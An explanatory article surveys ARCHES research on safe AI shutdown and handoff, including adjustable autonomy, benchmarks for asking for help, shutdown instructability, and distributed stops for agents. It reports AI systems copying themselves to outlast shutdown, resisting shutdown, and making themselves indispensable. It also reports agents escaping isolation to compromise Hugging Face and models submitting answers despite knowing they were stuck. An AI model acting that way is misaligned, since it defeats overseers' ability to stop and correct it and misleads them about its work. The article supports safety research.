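# Generalizable Shutdown and Handoff Methods, a Research Direction in ARCHES

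## What Critch and Krueger proposed

Generalizable shutdown and handoff methods are procedures by which an AI system could stop acting, or pass control to people or another system, without causing harm. "Generalizable" means that the same methods would work for many kinds of systems, including in untested situations. Shutting down the software that is driving a car at motorway speed, or an aircraft's autopilot in mid-climb, could kill the people on board unless a person or another system has taken control by the time the software stops.

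Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, listed generalizable shutdown and handoff methods as the ninth of twenty-nine research directions. Andrew Critch was at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and David Krueger at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. They wrote for AI researchers who already took some interest in whether AI could lead to human extinction and wanted technical problems to work on. They neither argued that extinction is likely nor ranked the directions. For most of the directions, they gave an analogy from human life, a scenario in which the work would matter, existing research to build on, and ways the work could backfire.

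### Delegation, and why a plug counts as control

Critch and Krueger organize their list of research directions around delegation, in which people give one or more AI systems responsibility for something they want done. They label each case by the number of human stakeholders, then the number of AI systems. Direction 9 falls under "single/single" delegation, from one stakeholder to one system. The stakeholder may be an institution if it is organized well enough for the system to treat it as one person.

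Delegation of any kind requires three human capabilities. Comprehension is the ability to understand how a system works and what it will do. Instruction is the ability to tell the system what it should do. Control is the ability to keep or regain hold of a situation involving the system, especially when the normal means of understanding or instructing it have failed. For example, a chief executive delegating to an employee has to know roughly what he can do, explain what she wants, and be able to revoke his computer login and building pass if he starts behaving erratically.

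Critch and Krueger consider the objection that pulling the plug is just another instruction, interpreted by the laws of physics. They reply that the plug differs from the keyboard in design and purpose, because it overrides input from every other channel. That difference matters for a handoff. People will want one precisely when the system has misunderstood them or they have misunderstood it, so a procedure that depends on the system understanding their wishes correctly is likely to fail when they need it.

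### From shutdown to handoff

Direction 9 starts by provisionally defining shutdown as a system "no longer exerting control over the environment". A self-driving car on the motorway meets that definition as soon as its software stops controlling it, even if nobody has taken over. Critch and Krueger therefore broaden the goal to what people generally want, which is a procedure that safely passes control of the situation to humans or to other AI systems. Shutdown is then the special case in which nobody needs to take over, as when someone closes a chess program. They borrow the word "handoff" from aviation, where one control center passes an aircraft to another, and from medicine, where one doctor passes responsibilities to the next.

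In Direction 9, a handoff moves control away from the system that has been acting, usually back to people. The word has since gained a nearly opposite meaning. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses "Handoff" for the process by which AI companies delegate their research and development to AI agents until no human remains in the loop.

The human analogy is an employee named Betty, whom a company hires for essential work. If Betty falls ill or stops cooperating, her colleagues have to cover for her until the company finds a replacement. This is hard to arrange, especially when she leaves unexpectedly. Her colleagues have less context and may have less experience, so she needs to leave notes they can understand. Much of the work of a handoff therefore happens long before anyone asks for it, while the outgoing party is still doing the job well.

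Critch and Krueger then extend the analogy to whole industries. When a company that is "too big to fail" malfunctions, the government has no way to replace it with a better one. The company is unstoppable, even without resisting, because nobody else can do what it does. Critch and Krueger see the same danger in AI, where switching off a faulty system may be politically impossible if it runs something like food distribution.

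They propose "entering a state from which a human controller can proceed safely" as a test of success. Whether a system passes depends on the human controller as much as on the machine. A car moving steadily down a clear lane is in a safe state if the driver is alert and has both hands free, but not if the driver is asleep. The test also does not specify when the system should begin the handoff, which is a separate problem.

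### The risks it targets, and why the method has to generalize

The motivation for Direction 9 depends on the concept of prepotent AI. Critch and Krueger call an AI technology *prepotent* if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and if no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even by unanimous agreement. A system could be prepotent without being superintelligent if it copied itself fast enough or manipulated people well enough.

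Safe handoffs are meant to reduce two risks. In unrecognized prepotence (Type 1b), developers deploy a system without realizing that it is or will become prepotent. In unrecognized misalignment (Type 1c), they deploy a system without realizing that it is or will become misaligned. A prepotent system is misaligned if humanity could not survive it. In both cases, the developers have based their precautions on a false understanding of the system. Because comprehension has failed, and instruction probably has too, they can rely only on control.

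Direction 9 is better understood as a way to keep systems from becoming prepotent than as a remedy once they have, because by definition nobody can stop a prepotent system. Critch and Krueger allow that a system may not become prepotent until some time after its release, and before then its operators might notice strange behavior and take back control. A system with a handoff procedure that people could always invoke successfully would arguably never become prepotent, since its effects would stay stoppable.

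Almost every piece of hardware or software already has a shutdown procedure that engineers designed for that product and can test on it. A carmaker, for example, can test an emergency stop repeatedly on a track. But some future uses of powerful AI may pose risks to society that no laboratory can simulate, so the first real test of a shutdown procedure would come in an actual emergency. Critch and Krueger argue that to deploy such a system responsibly, people may need principles of safe shutdown and handoff "known in advance to robustly generalize" to the high-stakes case.

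That standard is demanding. Machine-learning researchers call it distribution shift when a system meets situations unlike those it trained on, and a good record before the shift does not guarantee a good one after it. Meeting the standard would take some reason to expect the method to carry over. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) addresses the narrower question of when evidence that a system does not resist shutdown in one setting extends to a new one. Answering that question would not settle whether shutting down is itself safe.

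Critch and Krueger also suggest that training and drills for taking over from AI systems could give many people paid work and keep their minds in practice, which might ease both economic displacement by machines and the gradual weakening of human abilities. They qualify this side benefit with "perhaps" and offer no evidence for it, but the case for Direction 9 does not depend on it.

### The experiments they suggested

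In 2020 Critch and Krueger found little technical work on general strategies for shutting a system down or taking over from it. The related research they list varies in relevance. Much of the robotics literature on "safe handovers" is about a robot passing a physical object to a person, rather than control. Studies of drivers taking over from self-driving cars are more relevant, as is Electric Elves, an office assistant whose designers modeled mathematically when it should pass a decision to someone else.

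Critch and Krueger briefly suggest that, since human controllers are expensive, early prototypes could use another AI system, or a varied set of them, in place of the human recipient. Researchers could then test how general a handover technique is by trying it across a suite of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks where systems learn by trial and error. Critch and Krueger give OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of such tasks, as an example.

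To fill in the details, one could interrupt a trained system at a random moment in its task and give it a few steps to prepare the state it will leave behind. The stand-in would then take over, and the system's score would depend on how well the stand-in does from there. One would repeat this in environments not used in training. Varying the stand-ins matters, because a system that always hands over to the same partner could learn to leave situations that only this partner can manage.

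Such an experiment would miss some of what makes handoffs to humans hard, because a software stand-in can respond almost at once and needs no time to work out what is going on. Critch and Krueger call it a cheaper proxy. Elsewhere in the report, they point out that a self-driving car has to allow for human reaction time and that some situations may be too complex for people to take over responsibly. They also quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener on the danger of coupling fast machines to slow operators.

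The larger difficulty is that the proposed test is a set of simulations, while the argument for Direction 9 began with uses that no laboratory can simulate. Success across a hundred tasks would be evidence that a technique isn't tied to one of them, but far from enough to know in advance that it works on a power grid. The suites seem most useful for ruling out methods that fail.

### What could go wrong

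Critch and Krueger see false security as the main danger of their own proposal, because methods that work on today's systems could lead people to believe that stronger systems are safe too. One of their examples is a procedure for handing control of a car to its driver. It has only one recipient, so it does not cover an automated air traffic control system, which would have to hand over to several controllers at once, who must then coordinate among themselves. Their other example is a "suspend activity and power down" command, which is adequate for many simple systems. A powerful misaligned system might build and run copies of itself before the command takes effect, so that the original meets the definition of shutdown while its copies keep running.

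Safe shutdown becomes harder as the number of AI systems grows. Even if each system in a group has its own safe shutdown procedure, using all the procedures together may be unsafe, just as a hospital can spare one sick doctor but not all of its doctors on the same day. Shutting down only some of the systems can also be dangerous. For example, pilots routinely take off safely, but doing so is dangerous if the air traffic controllers have stopped working. Critch and Krueger offer no research direction for these cases and leave them as a challenge to their readers.

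*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the general point as a "shutdown assumption" that people can identify dangerous activity in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Copies of a system prevent the tracing. Shutting down the car on the motorway fails the last condition, even if everyone knows which machine to switch off.

### Corrigibility and deference are different problems

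Direction 10 in the same list is corrigibility. Critch and Krueger use the definition from Nate Soares and colleagues, under which a corrigible system "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though a rational agent would by default have incentives to resist. Such a system would not work against the people using the safe procedure that Direction 9 is meant to provide.

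A system can be corrigible without having a safe handoff, and vice versa. A car that lets its driver switch it off at full speed is corrigible but has no safe handoff. A grid controller might have an excellent plan for passing the grid to backup operators but act to prevent anyone from ordering it to do so. Research on corrigibility, including the off-switch game (a model of a machine choosing whether to let a human switch it off), mostly concerns this second kind of failure.

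Deference, Direction 11, means that a system leaves certain decisions to people even when it believes it knows better. The analogy is a doctor who is sure that a patient should take an anesthetic but must legally ask first, and expects the patient to refuse. Critch and Krueger want deference to include seeking correction, particularly before decisions that might make later correction impossible, whereas corrigibility can mean just accepting correction when it comes.

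Critch and Krueger also give an example of too much deference. If a powerful AI system managed a city's electrical grid and deferred to a single person's decision to shut it down, many people could suffer or die. The lack of a handoff is just as much a part of the problem. If the system could pass the grid to competent operators before it stopped, one person's bad decision would do far less harm, and it would matter less whether the system should have obeyed. How much deference is safe therefore depends partly on the quality of the shutdown procedure.

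### Later work under other names

Few later works on these problems are presented as work on Direction 9. One explicit descendant of the 2020 report is Critch's survey *Some AI research areas*, which assesses how existing research fields bear on existential risk. Critch says in it that he formed his views mostly through writing ARCHES.

The closest later treatment of the problem itself, *Human Control* (2023) by Carey and Everitt, does not cite the report. Carey and Everitt require, among other things, that people can always shut a system down without net harm. They note that switching off a system running an electricity network may be dangerous, and that shutdown should ideally return control to the user responsibly. Designers of software agents have a similar concern, which *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) discusses as "control transfer". When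 a user interrupts an agent partway through a job, the agent might stop at once or finish the current step, and somebody may then have to undo part of what it did.

The idea also has a counterpart in law. Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems must have a stop button or similar procedure that brings them to a halt "in a safe state". Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, points out that such requirements seldom specify what counts as a safe state. A reasonable first answer would be a state from which a human controller could proceed safely.

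## Deciding when to hand over control

A person can decide when a system should hand over control, but Direction 9 targets cases in which people have misunderstood the system and so may see no reason to step in. Much of the research therefore leaves the decision to the system. The system needs to ask for help often enough to avoid mistakes that someone else would not have made, but not so often that it saves no work.

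### Weighing a better decision against a delay

The model that Critch and Krueger cite comes from Electric Elves, a team of software assistants that helped a research group at the University of Southern California run its meetings. Each member had an assistant, called Friday, which tracked the member's location and could tell colleagues the member was running late or postpone a meeting.

The first version learned from its user's past choices when to ask the user and when to decide alone. When it asked, it waited indefinitely, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The designers then made it act alone after five minutes without a reply. One Friday agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the five minutes had run out, and another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

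*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) replaced the fixed rule with a calculation of each plan's value. The calculation uses the expected quality of each party's decision, the probability that the user will reply by a given time, and the harm caused by leaving the matter undecided until then. A plan's value is the quality of the eventual decision minus the harm caused by the delay, averaged over the possible reply times.

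In an invented example, Friday can either ask its user whether they will make a meeting or guess. The user's answer is worth 10 points and Friday's guess is worth 4, before subtracting points for delay. There is an even chance that the user replies in five minutes, which subtracts 1 point. Otherwise the reply takes an hour, which subtracts 20. Asking and waiting for the reply is worth ½(10 − 1) + ½(10 − 20) = −0.5, which is worse than the 4 points from guessing immediately. Asking, then guessing if there is no reply after five minutes, is worth ½(10 − 1) + ½(4 − 1) = 6.

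Now suppose the meeting is with the head of the division, and a wrong cancellation would be so embarrassing that Friday's guess is worth −20. The five-minute rule becomes a bad one:

| Plan | Guess worth 4 | Guess worth −20 |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 4 | −20 |
| Ask and wait | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Ask, then act after five minutes | 6 | −6 |
| Ask, then postpone the meeting for an hour | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The last row uses another feature of the model, which lets the system give up points for more time. Here the system loses 3 points by postponing but prevents any further loss from the delay, so the plan is worth ½(10 − 1) + ½(10 − 1 − 3). No plan is best in every situation. Scerri and colleagues prove that the system should plan to take a decision back only if, at some point, the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the gap in quality between the user's decision and its own.

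Ten people used the new version heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings were rescheduled, and the assistant, Friday, usually made at least half of those changes on its own. It never repeated the first version's worst mistakes. But some users started arriving early, in case their assistant decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

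This is a good record, but the worst outcome in that office was a cancelled meeting. The record also depended on the designers being able to estimate the inputs. They put the average reply time at five minutes when the user was at a workstation and an hour when the user had only a handheld device, and they assumed that every reply was correct. Friday also needed an estimate of how good its own decisions were. This is manageable when this week's meetings resemble last week's, but in an untested situation the estimate may be badly wrong. A system that overestimates its own decisions will keep control when it should hand it over, even if its arithmetic is correct.

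### The agent that ran past the coin

An obvious substitute for that figure is the system's own confidence, which ought to be low in an unfamiliar situation. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tests this in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right in training but could be anywhere in the test levels, where the agent jumped over it and kept going right. The agent had learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training, which is called goal misgeneralization.

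The experimenters let the agent ask for help from a mentor, a second agent that had trained on the test version and would choose the next action. The first agent asked whenever its confidence fell below a threshold taken from its training runs. Over 1,000 levels, the agent always did better with help than without it. But it mostly asked when it reached the right-hand wall, often after passing the coin, and rarely when it met the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than using any of the five confidence measures. An anomaly detector, which flags inputs unlike those seen in training, did only about as well as random asking.

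To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two coordinators directly on the test levels, which a real deployment would not allow. The one given the screen asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other, given only the agent's internal representation of the screen, asked less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), and tended to ask near ledges. The agent probably did not represent the coin at all, because running right had always been enough. If so, no measure of its confidence could have detected that the coin had moved. This result comes from one game and one training algorithm, but it is worrying for handoffs because the agent was otherwise competent and still did not notice that its task had changed.

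### Learning to yield and request control

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025), by much the same team, extends the study of this problem to many environments. It calls the problem Learning to Yield and Request Control (YRC) and provides a benchmark, YRC-Bench. Each problem involves a *novice* that has mastered the training tasks and an *expert* that is good at the test tasks, which are different. At every step, a *coordination policy* decides which of the two acts, so control can return to the novice as well as pass to the expert. The policy has access to the current state and the novice's internal workings, but not the expert's, and it has no contact with the expert until the test. Similarly, a system in an emergency might have to call on someone it has never worked with.

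On steps where the expert acts, the coordination policy receives

r = R(s, a) − α·R̄

where R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s, R̄ is the expert's average reward per step, and α is a price between 0 and 1. When the novice acts, there is no deduction. At α = 1, leaving everything to the expert earns about zero on average. Because the right price depends on the user, Danesh and colleagues score each policy over a range of prices.

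It is hard to choose among candidate policies when neither the expert nor the test tasks are available. The proposed solution is to simulate the handoff with two versions of the novice. The regular novice acts as the expert, since it is an expert on the training tasks, and a weakened version acts as the novice. The weakened version has had half the usual training or, for robot tasks, has learned from 10 demonstrations instead of 100. The policy that coordinates this pair best is then used in the real test.

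The rehearsal worked fairly well, since replacing it with a perfect forecast of test performance made little difference in most environments. But the experimenters used the novice's actual score on the test tasks to decide how weak the stand-in should be, and they left out environments where they could not get a close enough match. They call knowing that score a minimal assumption, which is fair for a benchmark, but an operator facing something truly new would not know it.

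They compared 23 methods in 19 environments (3 grid mazes, 11 video games and 5 robot-arm tasks), training and evaluating more than 2,600 policies. No method came first in more than 3 environments, and asking at random was again among the stronger methods. They measured the methods against an oracle that had trained on the test tasks with the expert present. Other methods came close to the oracle in only 3 environments. On the robot task of packing boxes, the weakest version of the oracle scored 0.83 and the best of the other methods scored 0.73. On the other four robot tasks, the oracle led by 20.9% to 40.3%.

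Most of the shortfall seems to come from the candidate policies. Using the oracle to propose policies brought large gains in 10 of the 19 environments. Rules such as "ask when confidence drops below this level" are apparently too simple to describe good coordination. Consistent with the CoinRun result, oracles with access to the raw environment usually beat those with access only to the novice's internal state.

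YRC-Bench is very close to the experiments Critch and Krueger suggested, with software in place of the human recipient and a suite of simulated environments. The paper doesn't cite them, although Danesh did the work as an intern at Critch's old center in Berkeley. It measures the timing of a handoff. The expert takes over in whatever state the novice has reached, at a fixed penalty, and can give control back one step later.

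### A guarantee when mistakes are permanent

Benchmarks can only sample situations, but Direction 9 calls for some assurance in advance. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical form of assurance. The paper starts with a problem in which an agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. On its own, the agent can't tell which is which without trying one, and it may then be stuck with low reward. Most learning theory assumes that the agent can recover from any error. Plaut and colleagues instead give the agent a mentor it can ask for help.

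The agent starts with no knowledge of its environment, never gets a reset, and may never see the same state twice. Before each action, it can ask the mentor, who shows what they would do in that state. *Regret* is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, from the same starting point. The theorem shows that, under standard assumptions of learning theory and one further assumption, an algorithm exists for which both the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps. Over a long enough run, the agent therefore earns almost as much reward per step as the mentor and rarely asks for help. This guarantee also limits the risk of disaster. An early disaster would take away a fixed share of all later reward, so regret can grow this slowly only if the chance of one shrinks towards zero.

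The further assumption is *local generalization*, which means that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states, though less reliably the more the states differ. The algorithm needs a measure of distance between states, and the agent asks for help when the current state is too far from the familiar ones.

CoinRun shows how this could fail. The coin takes up very few pixels, so a screen with the coin in the middle is almost identical, pixel by pixel, to one without it. An agent that measured distance by comparing pixels would treat the scene as familiar and keep going. The theorem's assumption would not hold, so its guarantee would not apply, but nobody would find out until afterwards. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so an agent that matches a mentor who makes fatal mistakes will make them too.

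The run needed to guarantee low average regret grows quickly with n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The bound on regret grows as the number of steps raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants, halving the guaranteed average regret takes a run 16 times as long when n is 1, and about 4 million times as long when n is 10. The result seems more valuable as a proof that safe learning by asking is possible than as a design for a robot with a camera.

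### When language models ask

Agents built on large language models face the same decision whenever they work on a task for someone. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, split it into estimating the chance of being right and weighing a wrong action against asking. If a wrong action is four times as bad as asking, an agent should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − ¼, or 75%. They tested eight models on tasks such as loan approval and content moderation, and found overconfidence in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. They then trained one small model to reason explicitly about this tradeoff. When the prompt included an accuracy figure for the case at hand, the model made the right choice essentially every time. Without the figure, it made one up and chose correctly about 84% of the time. The weighing, which Electric Elves had already handled,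 was easy to teach, but the model was still weak at estimating its own accuracy.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on longer jobs, where the need to ask emerges partway through. It uses 300 software and database tasks with three to five gaps planted in each, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" with no definition of "quick". The agent could not guess or look up the missing information, but it could ask a simulated colleague, who replied only if a question addressed one of the gaps. The scores below show the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information supplied and then when it had to ask.

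| Model | Database, all supplied | Database, must ask | Software, all supplied | Software, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

A model fails a task if it misses a single gap. The best model found only 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, and none found more than 37% in the software tasks. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing, but Claude often did. In 45% of one class of its failures, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. A system can therefore recognize that it can't complete a task and still not hand over control.

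These models date from spring 2026, and their successors may well do better, especially since the skill improves with training. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for useful questions and penalized it for useless ones. It then asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database work alone also improved its questions on software work, and vice versa. That transfer is the most encouraging result so far for general handoff methods, although the two kinds of work are fairly similar. It also involves only the mildest form of handoff, in which the agent gets an answer and continues the task itself.

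An instruction may be enough to get an agent to quit a task. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 144 simulated scenarios with risky tools and vague requests. Telling the models that they must quit if they could not rule out harm raised their average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Telling them only that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. But every scenario contained some kind of trap, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often the same instruction would make an agent abandon ordinary work. Such instructions also do not always help. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) tested open-weight models in 400 simulated episodes and found that prompts about uncertainty can backfire.

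There is less evidence from real use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Asking more often on harder tasks is desirable, but Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

### Asking early enough

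In nearly all these experiments, the recipient is competent and immediately available. The CoinRun mentor acts on the same frame in which the agent asks, and the simulated colleague in HiL-Bench always has the answer. Only Electric Elves allowed for slow replies, but it relied on known average reply times and treated every reply as correct.

A human recipient needs time to take over, so the system would have to predict that it will soon be unable to cope, which is harder than noticing that it already can't. The coordinator that asked for help on seeing the coin would be too late if the mentor needed three seconds to respond, because the character would already have jumped over it. If the warning comes late, the system needs something safe to do while it waits. A car on the motorway has fewer options for this than Friday, which could postpone the meeting.

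## Leaving a safe state and a recipient who can take over

A system can hand over control at the right moment and still cause harm, if it stops in a dangerous state or if nobody is able to take over. Carey and Everitt define what a harmless stop requires. In their model, a human either requests shutdown (H = 0) or doesn't, the system either shuts down (S = 0) or keeps going, and the outcome has a value U to the human, with zero as neutral. They call a system *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

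- *Obedience*: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the human requests shutdown, the system is certain to shut down, along with any other agents it has created. The "do" means that this must hold even in situations where the human would not actually have made the request.
- *Vigilance*: the human requests shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she expects stopping to be better than continuing. She may also request it more often than that.
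- *Caution*: E[U with S = 0] ≥ 0. The expected value of shutting the system down is at least neutral.

Together, these conditions guarantee that the system's expected value is at least zero. A vigilant human asks for shutdown whenever stopping is better than continuing, and an obedient system complies, so she expects to do at least as well as if the system always shut down. Caution means that always shutting down is worth at least zero.

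If people aren't careful, a system could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose a city's grid controller develops a fault. Leaving it running does 40 units of harm, stopping it abruptly does 100, and a staged handover to human operators does none. If an abrupt stop is the only option, a sensible operator leaves the controller running, because that does less harm. The controller is then uncontrollable in practice, even though the operator is vigilant and it would obey if she pressed the stop button. If a staged handover is available, she presses the button and the city is unharmed.

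A real operator would also be unsure whether there was a fault. Suppose a healthy controller is worth 10 and stopping it loses c. If the probability of a fault is p, leaving the controller running is worth 10 − 50p on average, so she should stop it when p exceeds (10 + c)/50. With the staged handover, where c is 0, she needs to be only 20% sure of a fault. If c is 20, she needs to be 60% sure, and if it is 40 or more, no evidence is enough. Reducing the loss from stopping therefore partly makes up for poor information, which helps in the cases Direction 9 addresses, where people have misunderstood the system.

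A weakness of the caution condition is that it averages over situations. If shutting the controller down leaves the city 1 point above neutral on 99 days out of 100 and 50 points below it on the other day, the controller passes, but that one day could be the day of the emergency. A safe handoff needs a stronger condition, that shutdown is harmless in the particular situation where people need it.

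### How engineers make stopping safe

Engineers have long designed machines to account for the danger of an abrupt stop. As Perez describes, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines distinguishes a category 0 stop, which cuts the power immediately, from a category 1 stop, which brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. Similarly, escalators in Washington's Metro slowed gently over up to 60 inches in a routine stop, but the emergency button stopped them at once, which could make riders fall.

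In a chemical plant, the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so cutting the power could cause an explosion. Engineers therefore plan the shutdown sequence in advance and add several layers of protection. Operators respond to alarms first. If a measurement crosses a set threshold, an automatic system closes valves and brings the plant to a defined safe state. Relief valves and physical containment provide backup if that fails. Designers commonly design the automatic system so that a loss of power or signal also moves the plant towards the safe state. In 2017, attackers planted malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant to reprogram its safety controllers. The controllers failed into their safe state and shut the plant down, which led investigators to find the malware.

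A safe state also has to last. In July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million liters of crude oil on a slope about seven miles above the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The hand brakes were too weak to hold the train alone, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down, following the railway's instructions. The air brakes lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. An AI system could likewise hand over a grid or a factory that seems safe but becomes dangerous because the successor doesn't know which of the system's routine actions were keeping it stable.

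### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

An automated car that cannot continue its journey needs to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term is misleading, because the definition requires a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash but does not require the remaining risk to be minimal.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The empty taxi began to brake only a quarter of a second before it hit her. It ran over her and stopped in under two seconds. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, because its software had classified the collision as a side impact and had not recognized that she was underneath. The taxi dragged her about 20 feet at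 up to 7.7 mph. It might have gone on for as much as 100 feet if a slipping wheel had not triggered another automatic stop. A law firm's investigation, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator, confirms the pullover and the 20-foot drag.

Once the taxi had stopped, staying put was probably safest, but the fallback made it move. The designers had relied on the car to identify the type of collision correctly, which is hard in the unusual cases where a fallback matters most. One of the car's cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The engineers who analyzed the crash for the investigation concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

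Krisher (2023) reported for the Associated Press that Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software so that they would remain stationary in similar cases. This is a sensible fix for this type of collision, but neither "stay where you are" nor "pull over" works as a general rule. A car stopped on a railway crossing, for example, needs to move. Before the collision, Cruise's cars had also been in trouble with the city for obstructing emergency responders and adding to congestion.

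### Whether anyone can take over

Koopman argues that the taxi should at least have needed approval from Cruise's remote assistance staff before it moved again. The staff, who were contractors in Arizona, connected to the car's video and audio within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that fast machines and slower humans "do not gear together without serious difficulties". One remedy is for the system to stay in a safe state while the recipient catches up, as the taxi could have done by staying where it was.

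The other remedy is to give the recipient more notice. A distracted driver has to look up and work out what is happening before taking the wheel. *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2020) proposes a planner that simulates where the car's current decisions will lead and looks for situations the car could not handle reliably. The car could then warn the driver early and explain the problem, or find another route and avoid the handover. The paper also outlines a driving-simulator study to compare a simple alert with an earlier request, an explanation, or both.

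Such a planner can warn only of dangers it can represent. Almost five seconds before the Cruise taxi hit the pedestrian, its predicted paths for her and for the other car were consistent with the two colliding, but the software did not account for that possibility, so the car did not use the information it had for an early warning.

Even a recipient with enough time may lack context. Cruise's remote staff apparently knew almost immediately that the taxi had dragged the pedestrian, but the company's crisis team in San Francisco had to work this out early the next morning. More information does not always help. At a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, where a toxic release killed four workers, alarms in the control room signaled high pressure, but the operators attributed the pressure to a familiar problem with water in the pipes.

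People also often fail to use a stop that is available. Perez cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to abandon every one. People's attention also fades when they monitor a process that rarely requires intervention. Vigilance in Carey and Everitt's sense is therefore a demanding assumption, even for trained professionals who are able to stop the process.

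Pistillo and colleagues, writing for the AI safety organization Apollo Research in November 2026, estimate that humans review less than 0.01% of the activity of agents working inside AI companies. They base this on the companies' own figures. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. OpenAI's figures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its agents' coding sessions go on to further review.

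A low review rate leaves people poorly prepared to take over, though it is not necessarily careless, since much of this work is presumably routine and the monitors are meant to pick out what is suspicious. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, and a person who had read 50 transcripts would know almost nothing about what most of them were working on. Anthropic also reports that sessions with its model Claude spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, which creates pressure to involve people less. As in the grid example, people who know this little need a way to stop the agents that causes little enough disruption to use on weak evidence.

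### Stopping many connected agents

Perez distinguishes four kinds of interruption: simple, sequenced, networked and distributed. An escalator needs only a simple stop, which anyone nearby can make. A chemical plant needs a sequenced one, carried out by trained operators. A railway needs a networked stop, because halting one train endangers the train behind it. An 1898 London rule book required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, placing small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver.

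A system may also need to keep running until it reaches a safe place to stop. On modern British trains, a passenger alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver but does not apply the brakes, so the driver can continue to a platform where people can get off. This works only if the passengers know someone has taken charge. When a London Underground carriage filled with smoke in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm and saw no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

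AI agents need a distributed stop, because no single company controls everything they run on. An agent usually consists of a model that produces instructions and an ordinary program that carries them out, often on different companies' servers. Perez lists six places to interrupt it, none of which is enough alone:

| Where to interrupt | Why that may not be enough | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
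| The model's output | Earlier instructions may still take effect | Model provider |
| Access to tools and services | The program may retry or find another route | Company deploying the agent |
| The program's server | Someone can restart the program elsewhere | Deploying company or cloud operator |
| The model's servers | The program keeps running, with requests already sent | Model provider |
| The processors | Export controls cover buying chips, not running them | Chip maker or regulator |
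| The power supply | Effects elsewhere remain, and logs may be lost | Utility or data center |

None of these interruptions recalls a message or reverses a payment. A person taking over therefore needs a record of what the agent has already done or started, and cutting the power could destroy that record.

During a test in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Whoever notices the harm may be able to defend their own systems but not shut down the agents, while the company that could shut them down may not yet know there is a problem.

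### How often anyone stops a harmful system

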